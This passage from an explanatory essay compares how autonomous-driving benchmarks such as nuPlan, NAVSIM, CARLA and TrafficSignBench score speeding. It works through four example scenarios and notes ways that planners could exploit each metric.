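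The programmers had to decide whether a small excess counts, whether a minute of speeding is one offence or dozens, and whether a longer offence is worse. nuPlan's designers faced similar choices. nuPlan takes ten readings a second, or 150 in a 15-second scene, so the strictest program would issue 150 tickets to the driver doing 33 mph in a 30 mph zone. nuPlan instead makes a single deduction for the total excess.

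The recording also contained unintended speeding on hills, where the car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to it. The blog post treats this as a reason for a small buffer. This is a better reason than common practice because it applies to a driver who is trying to obey the limit, but it doesn't justify a planner aiming for 33 mph.

Robohub reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software, all but one said no, and she agreed only on condition that she could build in a secret exemption for herself. The answers fit the view of Hartzog and colleagues that lawmakers wrote many laws expecting police to show leniency, and that enforcing them perfectly would be harsh. But leniency concerns how to treat people after they break a rule. A planner that keeps to 30 mph in a 30 mph zone doesn't need it, and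 a driver who does 33 can deserve it without having been right to speed.

The experiment used one journey and students with no legal training, so specialists' results might vary less. It still undermines the idea that software can simply adopt the limit as people understand it, because people who had grown up with the same custom of lenient enforcement turned it into very different rules. Any company that programs a car to follow custom would have to choose one of them. Shay and her colleagues wanted a body with rule-making authority to make that choice in a published specification, because details that look minor to a programmer can decide who has broken the law.

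## Ways to score speed when the law and common practice differ

Four examples help to compare ways of scoring speed:

- Empty street: a car drives at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone with nobody else around.
- Freeway: a car drives at 68 mph where the limit is 65 and the traffic around it is doing 70.
- School: a car passes a school at 25 mph in a 20 mph zone.
- Merge: a car joining a 65 mph freeway does 70 mph for three seconds to reach a gap, then slows to 65.

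In a 15-second scene, nuPlan's speed-limit term gives a sub-score of 0.40 to the cars on the empty street and the freeway, 0 to the car by the school and 0.80 to the merging car. The term depends only on the average excess over the limit, so the school and the faster traffic don't affect the score. Other benchmarks treat speed very differently, and several don't penalise speeding.

### Penalising slowness but not speeding

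Researchers have used the public leaderboard of CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns, to compare systems that drive from camera images. The leaderboard's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, list the main factors, including 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for ignoring a stop sign. A car that fails to maintain a minimum speed can lose up to 30 per cent of its score. The list has no factor for exceeding the speed limit, so all four cars would score as well as if they had obeyed the limit.

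An earlier version of the leaderboard had no penalty for slowness either. According to Renz and colleagues, most systems then drove very slowly, because that makes it much easier to react to other road users.

Multiplying penalties can also reward a car for stopping before it reaches its destination. On a long route, each further infraction may lower the score more than the extra distance raises it. An early version of the system Renz and colleagues tested scored 4.49 out of 100 when it stopped after 1,800 metres, 6.87 after 2,100 and 6.35 after 2,400, though some of that variation may be chance. A speeding factor in the same formula would strengthen the incentive to stop early.

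Bench2Drive, which runs on CARLA, largely avoids this problem by using 220 short routes of about 150 metres. It also removes the slowness penalty from the driving score and reports efficiency separately. Efficiency is the tested car's speed divided by the speed of nearby vehicles. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) notes that the same system gets a higher driving score under these rules than under CARLA's.

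A car travelling at 68 mph in 70 mph traffic has an efficiency of 97 per cent, and one at 77 mph has an efficiency of 110 per cent. The measure keeps rising above both the speed limit and the speed of traffic. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports values as high as 188 on a related set of routes. A developer who treated efficiency as a target could raise it by making the car overtake all other traffic.

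Speed also affects scores meant to measure something else. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still. A corrected measure based on distance reduced the correlation to 0.06. Earlier results suggested that systems with better driving scores were less comfortable, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers compared systems at the same speed.

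### Leaving the speed limit out

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues built a speed-limit term for NAVSIM, the benchmark that scores four-second trajectories from nuPlan's recordings, but left it out of the score. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* gives "technical issues or little impact" as the reasons for omitting this term and one for driving direction, without specifying which applied to speed. A small impact would be unsurprising, because most planners already keep to the limit well in nuPlan.

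NAVSIM's progress term still limits what a planner can gain by speeding. It measures distance against PDM-Closed, whose target speed never exceeds the limit, and the progress sub-score can't exceed 1. So on the empty street, a car at 30 mph gets full marks, and a car at 33 gets the same score. But a planner that starts a scene slowly can make up the distance by speeding, which wouldn't raise its score under nuPlan's formula.

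The human drivers do well under this score. *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) lists them at 94.8 out of 100 and the best planner in its comparison at 91.6. The main reason is how the scenes were selected, not the absence of a speeding penalty. Dauner and colleagues removed scenes in which the human scored below 80, because those failures often came from data errors. They also removed scenes that were too easy. Together, these two filters raised the human average on the training recordings from 90.9 to 94.9.

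The points they still lose are almost all for progress, so people who sometimes speed covered less ground than PDM-Closed could within the limit.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of NAVSIM with nine sub-scores. Like the first, it has none for the speed limit. Across 83 planners, a reduced form of the new score accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop score. A score can evidently leave out the limit and still rank planners much as nuPlan does. That could change if developers trained planners on a score that ignores speeding.

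### Excusing what the human also did

The second version of NAVSIM excuses some violations that the human driver also committed. It applies this rule to each sub-score:

filtered sub-score = 1 if the human's sub-score is 0, otherwise the planner's own sub-score

*CLOVER* (2026) gives the same formula and says it is meant to reduce false penalties. The *Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* by Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) gives two examples. In one, a truck hid a traffic light and the dataset wrongly recorded it as red, so the human driver appeared to run it. In the other, the human driver made a safe, narrow turn close to a parked car and failed the test for time to collision.

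The filter doesn't affect speeding in NAVSIM, which has no speed-limit term. It would have strange effects if added to nuPlan's term, because it applies only when the human's sub-score is exactly zero. That requires the human to average at least 5 mph over the limit. If the human drove at 33 mph on the 30 mph street, the human's sub-score would be 0.40, so a planner that copied the human would also get 0.40. If the human drove at 35 mph, the human's sub-score would be zero, and every planner, including one driving at 60 mph, would get full marks.

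If the human drove exactly as the tested car did in each of the four examples, the filter would excuse only the car passing the school, which is probably the most dangerous of the four.

A pass-or-fail speed term would make the filter even more lenient, since a human at 31 mph would excuse a planner at 60. A designer could instead penalise only the part of the planner's excess above the human's, so a planner at 35 mph would lose marks for 2 mph where the human drove at 33. But the planner's score would then depend on the recorded driver's speed. A planner at 33 mph would get full marks if the driver did 33 and only 0.40 if the driver did 30 on the same street.

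The filter is better at correcting errors in the map. If the map's limit is 5 mph too low, a human driving at the signed limit gets a sub-score of zero, and the filter removes the mistaken penalty for every planner. But the benchmark can't distinguish this driver from one who really was 5 mph over the limit. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that the filter hides important failures, since "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety".

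Changing the filter also makes older results hard to compare with newer ones. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses a separate name for scores calculated before the official leaderboard adopted a correction to the filter. Any benchmark that added a similar filter for speed would need to rescore its older entries.

### Pass or fail on a posted sign

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich et al., 2026) tests whether planners obey individual signs. It places 34 kinds of sign on simulated roads copied from maps of Moscow, and includes 5,800 test scenes in which a planner has to act to comply. A planner passes a scene only if it never breaks the sign's rule and reaches its destination, so it can't pass by standing still.

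The table gives some of their results for four types of speed scene, which cover maximum, minimum and area-wide limits. Efficiency is an average over all scenes in the benchmark.

| Planner | Speed scenes passed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT-2 | 29.8% | 208.4 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 26.6% | 115.1 |
| PPO | 17.0% | 151.1 |
| CaRL | 10.2% | 149.4 |
| CaRL with the sign's rule imposed | 95.2% | 122.0 |
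| PlanT-2 after training on signs | 96.2% | 99.9 |

The first four planners received no information about the signs, so the low pass rates don't show that planners ignore limits they know about. When Smirnova and colleagues hid the type of sign from the trained version of PlanT-2, its pass rate in a sample of speed scenes fell from 96.3 to 17.5 per cent.

The results also illustrate the risk of rewarding speed relative to traffic. Across nine planners, those that drove faster tended to pass fewer of the speed scenes (the rank correlation between efficiency and success was −0.70). Nine planners are too few for a precise estimate, and several were variants of the same one.

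Smirnova and colleagues state no tolerance for the speed check. Taken literally, the check fails a car at 31 mph in a 30 mph zone just as it does at 60, and all four examples fail. A planner could avoid failing by aiming slightly below the limit, much as the researchers set PlanT-2's target 3 km/h above the posted minimum when they trained it to obey minimum-speed signs. It could also drive far below the limit, because arriving sooner earns no credit.

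A combined pass rate can also understate how often a model obeys signs. Across all sign types, the trained PlanT-2 passed 72 per cent of scenes, but it broke the sign's rule in only 3.4 per cent. In 24.7 per cent, it obeyed the sign but failed to reach the destination.

### Matching a requested speed

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe Bench2Drive-Speed, a benchmark that gives the car a desired speed at every moment on 48 routes. A speed-adherence score measures how closely the car matches that speed, and the usual driving score still penalises collisions and other infractions. Neither score measures compliance with the speed limit. If a passenger requests 33 mph on the 30 mph street, a car that stays at 30 gets a lower adherence score than one that drives at 33.

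Their own system rates possible speeds by collision risk and by whether the car could stop at traffic lights and stop signs. It then chooses the speed closest to the request among those it rates as safe. The speed limit isn't among its criteria. Adding the system to TFv6, an existing planner, raised adherence from 69.6 to 82.5 but lowered the driving score from 92.6 to 88.5.

The adherence score is hard to interpret on its own. TFv6 can't receive speed requests, yet it scored 69.6, slightly above the 69.2 of a system designed to follow them. Its normal speed happened to be close to many of the requested speeds. A planner could therefore get a respectable score by learning which speed requests are common in the benchmark.

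### Matching human speeds

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, launched in 2023, rewards speeds similar to those of human drivers, but it tests models of traffic, which supply the other road users in a simulation. Each entry receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring software estimates how probable the recorded behaviour was, given the spread of those 32 versions. It does this for speed and several other features, and gives more weight to collisions and to leaving the road.

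Suppose the recorded driver did 33 mph in a 30 mph zone. A model scores well on speed if a third of its simulations have the driver doing about 33, because the recorded speed is then fairly probable under the model. It scores poorly if all of them have the driver doing 30, because the recorded speed is then very unlikely. A model that spreads its simulations over many speeds can avoid very low scores, but it can't score highly either.

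This standard suits simulated traffic because that traffic should predict what a real car will meet. A planner that keeps to a 30 mph limit needs testing among drivers who do 33 and may follow closely or overtake. If all the simulated cars obeyed the limit, the test would leave out situations where obeying it might be dangerous. A planner's job, by contrast, is to decide how its own car should drive.

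*iPad* (2025) uses a similar idea to score a planner's proposals. It divides the planner's progress by that of an expert driver and inverts any ratio above 1. A planner driving at 30 mph scores 0.91 if the expert drove at 33, and so does a planner driving at 33 if the expert drove at 30. A planner can't gain by going faster than the expert, but it loses marks for keeping to the limit when the expert was speeding.

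One expert's speed is also an unreliable standard. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran Think2Drive, the software that produced Bench2Drive's expert driving, three times on a route where it had to brake hard. Its speed at the same point had an average standard deviation of 3.0 m/s (nearly 7 mph) between runs, more than twice the 3 mph excess on the empty street. A benchmark could reduce the problem by comparing a planner with many drivers on the same road.

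### A tolerance followed by a rising penalty

A simple change to nuPlan's term would leave small excesses unpenalised. For example, a designer could allow 2 mph and then deduct a tenth of the sub-score for each further mile per hour:

speed-limit sub-score = 1 − (excess − 2 mph) ÷ 10 mph

The sub-score stays at 1 while the car is less than 2 mph over the limit and falls to 0 at 12 mph over. Averaging it over the scene gives 0.90 for the car on the empty street. A planner whose speed swings between 29 and 31 mph is not penalised. The penalty also keeps rising well beyond 5 mph over the limit, the point at which nuPlan's penalty stops increasing.

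A planner could exploit a 2 mph tolerance by treating it as part of the limit, aiming for 32 mph all the time in a 30 mph zone to make more progress. Restricting how long it can use the tolerance, for example to three seconds per scene, would discourage this while still allowing for small errors in speed control and brief excesses on hills.

The reason for the tolerance should determine its size. A tolerance for small errors in speed control might be 1 or 2 mph. The British police guidance would allow 4 mph over a 20 mph limit, 5 over a 30 and 8.5 over a 65, but adopting it would mean following enforcement practice, which has little to do with a planner's accuracy.

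A squared penalty has a similar effect without a fixed threshold. If the deduction is (excess ÷ 10 mph)², a car loses 0.01 at 1 mph over, 0.09 at 3 mph and 0.25 at 5 mph. Hajieghrary and colleagues use squared penalties inside their planner because this form made their calculations more reliable, and they note that very small violations are barely penalised. In theory, a proportional penalty with a large enough weight would make the planner obey a rule exactly whenever it could.

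### Weighting the penalty by injury risk

Driving five miles per hour over the limit is more worrying beside a school than on a freeway slip road, so a benchmark could base the penalty on expected harm. Its designer would have to estimate how often someone enters the car's path, whether the car could stop in time, and how badly a collision at the remaining speed would injure that person.

The physics of stopping is the easiest part. Using the same braking assumptions as Waymo's example, a car at 25 mph hits an obstacle at about 18 mph where a car at 20 would just have stopped. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues use an even simpler formula to rate speeds on the approach to a traffic light:

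required braking = speed² ÷ (2 × distance to the stop line)

A benchmark could score speed by how hard the car would have to brake to stop before the nearest place where a pedestrian might step out. A speed would get full marks if that braking is comfortable, and the marks would fall to zero as the braking approaches the car's maximum. If a parked van stands 12 metres ahead, a car at 20 mph would need to brake at 3.3 m/s² and one at 25 mph at 5.2 m/s². nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.05 m/s² lies between the two. This calculation leaves out reaction time, so a real car would need to brake harder.

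Estimating how often someone steps out is much harder. An empty pavement in a 15-second recording doesn't mean that the pavement is usually empty. The designer would need pedestrian counts, school hours and crash records for similar streets. A planner could exploit errors in those estimates by speeding wherever the model wrongly predicts that nobody will appear.

A penalty for total risk wouldn't need the speed limit. In a 30 mph zone, it might penalise a car for driving at 30 past a row of parked vans and barely penalise one for doing 33 on a wide, empty road. A designer who also wanted to enforce the law could penalise only the risk added by exceeding the limit, but this would leave dangerous driving below the limit unpenalised.

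### Ranking the rules by priority

In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy proposed a method called rulebooks. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a trajectory violates it. The rules have an order of priority, though some may have no priority over one another. Software compares two trajectories on the most important rule first, and considers a lower rule only if the trajectories are equal on the higher ones.

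Suppose the rulebook puts safety first, then the speed limit, then progress. If 30 and 33 mph are equally safe on the empty street under the safety rule, 30 mph ranks higher because it is legal. The merging car may do 70 mph if entering the gap at 65 would be dangerous. But if it could slow down and join safely behind the next vehicle, that option ranks higher because it is just as safe and also legal. The rulebook therefore allows speeding only when no legal option is as safe.

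On the freeway, 65 mph ranks above 68 if the designer writes the safety rule to cover only the distance to the car in front. If the rule also covers vehicles approaching quickly from behind, 68 might rank higher.

A strict order can also give absurd results, because any improvement in safety outweighs everything ranked below it, including the speed limit and progress. A tiny reduction in estimated collision risk could justify driving 20 mph over the limit. More often, such a reduction would favour driving at 10 mph. To prevent this, the designer has to decide which differences in risk are too small to count.

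Hajieghrary and colleagues use an approximate version in their planner. It has four levels, for safety, regulations, comfort and efficiency, with much larger penalties at the higher levels. A big enough gain at a lower level can still outweigh a small violation above it. The planner also records how far it relaxes each rule, so engineers can check its decisions. It relaxed the speed-limit rule in 1.6 per cent of time steps and the collision rule in 2.5 per cent.

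This design appears to create a loophole because, at each time step, it penalises the planner only for the largest violation at each level. The regulatory level includes both the speed limit, in metres per second, and the distance from the human's route, in metres. If the car is 2 metres beyond the permitted distance, it can also exceed the speed limit by 2 m/s (4.5 mph) without extra penalty. The planner relaxed the route rule in about 17 per cent of time steps.

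Hajieghrary and colleagues don't report whether the loophole caused any speeding. If it did, that would fit their finding that the planner did worse than the human on the speed limit mainly in scenes where it strayed furthest from the human's path. A benchmark that used priorities could avoid the loophole by giving each rule its own penalty.

### Reporting separate marks

A benchmark could also report legality and human likeness separately. Hajieghrary and colleagues recommend reporting log-coupled rules apart from the others, so that a score for good driving doesn't also reward imitation.

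A benchmark could measure legality by publishing the average and largest excess over the limit and the share of time above it. It could also measure likeness to human driving by publishing the difference between the planner's speed and the speeds people drive on that road. It would then report the freeway car as 3 mph over the limit and 2 mph slower than the traffic. People who disagree about which standard should prevail could use the same results.

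Separate scores are less useful if researchers quote only one. Bench2Drive reports efficiency separately, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' main comparison on its 220 routes lists only driving score and success rate, neither of which penalises slow driving. A developer could similarly make a planner drive more like a human and leave the speeding figures in an appendix. Leaderboards could prevent this by showing both scores, or by requiring planners to meet a minimum standard of legality before ranking them on anything else.

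### What each design needs and assumes

| Design | Data needed to score speed | Position it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise only slowness | Speed of traffic or a minimum speed | Keeping up matters more than the limit |
| No speed-limit term | None | Legal speed is outside the test |
| Excuse the human's violations | Speed limits and the human log | A trained driver's violation is probably justified |
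| Pass or fail on the sign | Speed limits | Any excess is wrong |
| Match a request | The passenger's chosen speed | The passenger should decide |
| Match human speeds | Recordings of many drivers | Typical behaviour is the standard |
| Tolerance, then a penalty | Speed limits and a reason for the tolerance | The limit matters, but small excesses don't |
| Weight by injury risk | Crash, traffic and pedestrian data | Harm matters more than legality |
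| Rank rules by priority | Speed limits and a measure of safety | The limit applies unless obeying it is less safe |
| Report separate marks | Speed limits and human recordings | Readers should decide |

Leaving the speed limit out of a benchmark's score can encourage speeding when developers train planners to raise that score. In *Plan-R1*'s experiment without a speed reward, the planner sped more than the version trained only to imitate people.

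Every design that uses speed limits also depends on accurate maps. A strict pass-or-fail test is the most vulnerable, because an error of 1 mph in the limit can change the result. A tolerance absorbs small errors, but limits usually differ from one another by at least 5 mph, so an error in the map would normally exceed a tolerance of 2 mph.

### The four examples compared

The next table applies the numerical designs to the four examples. The result for NAVSIM's filter assumes that the human drove the same way as the tested car. The last row uses Elvik's version of the power model to estimate the added risk of a fatal crash, with his urban exponent for the street and the school and his rural exponent for the freeway.

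| Scoring rule | Empty street | Freeway | School | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan's speed-limit term | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The same with NAVSIM's filter | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 |
| CARLA and NAVSIM | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| TrafficSignBench | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 2 mph tolerance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| British police tolerance | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
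| Squared penalty | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Added risk of a fatal crash | 28% | 20% | 79% | 7% |

Apart from the filter, every rule that separates the examples ranks the school worst. The rules differ more in how much they deduct than in how they order the examples. On the empty street, nuPlan deducts six times as much as a rule with a 2 mph tolerance, and a rule based on British police guidance deducts nothing.

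The risk estimates are rough, because Elvik fitted his models to average traffic speeds. His exponential model would give the empty street and the freeway the same 47 per cent increase. The percentages also compare each car with one that keeps to the same limit, so they don't account for there being more people on foot near a school than on a freeway. That difference is a strong reason to penalise the school example more heavily.

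None of the numerical rules accounts for the traffic doing 70 mph on the freeway. A designer who thinks it is dangerous to drive more slowly than other cars would do better to include that danger in a safety measure than to raise the tolerance on every road. A higher tolerance would also apply to the empty street, where there is no traffic to keep up with.

The choice of scoring method matters less for the ranking of humans and planners than these differences suggest. Giving the human log full marks for speed would raise its overall nuPlan score by only about 0.9 points. A strict pass-or-fail term would have a larger effect. If a tenth of the scenes contain some speeding, it would lower the human log's speed-limit sub-score from about 96.5 to 90 and its overall score by about 1.6 points. Planners that briefly exceed the limit by a fraction of a mile per hour would also lose points, so the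 effect on the ranking is uncertain.

### How people judge speed

Human judgements could help designers decide how large a penalty should be, but there is little evidence about small excesses. In *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022) asked 146 people to rate driving in the CARLA simulator. Each watched five videos of about 30 seconds and rated how well the driver stayed in the lane, kept to the speed limit and left a safe distance. They also ranked these three requirements according to the driving they had seen. Participants averaged more than 22 years of driving experience.

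Puranic and colleagues tested whether their software would rank the requirements as people did. Its rankings differed from the participants' in 47.5 per cent of positions, compared with 66 per cent for random rankings. They do not report how ratings changed with the amount of speeding. One of the researchers drove in all 15 videos, so the sample of driving was also narrow.

In its survey, the RAC asked more directly about speeding within the police tolerance, and most motorists accepted it in some circumstances. But they were judging a policy described in words. Someone watching a video might not notice the difference between 30 and 33 mph unless the speed appeared on screen, and might object once it did. Ratings could also depend on whether viewers imagine being in the car or crossing the road in front of it. Neither study included a comparison of the same drive at 30 and 33 mph, which would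 be the most useful comparison for setting a tolerance.
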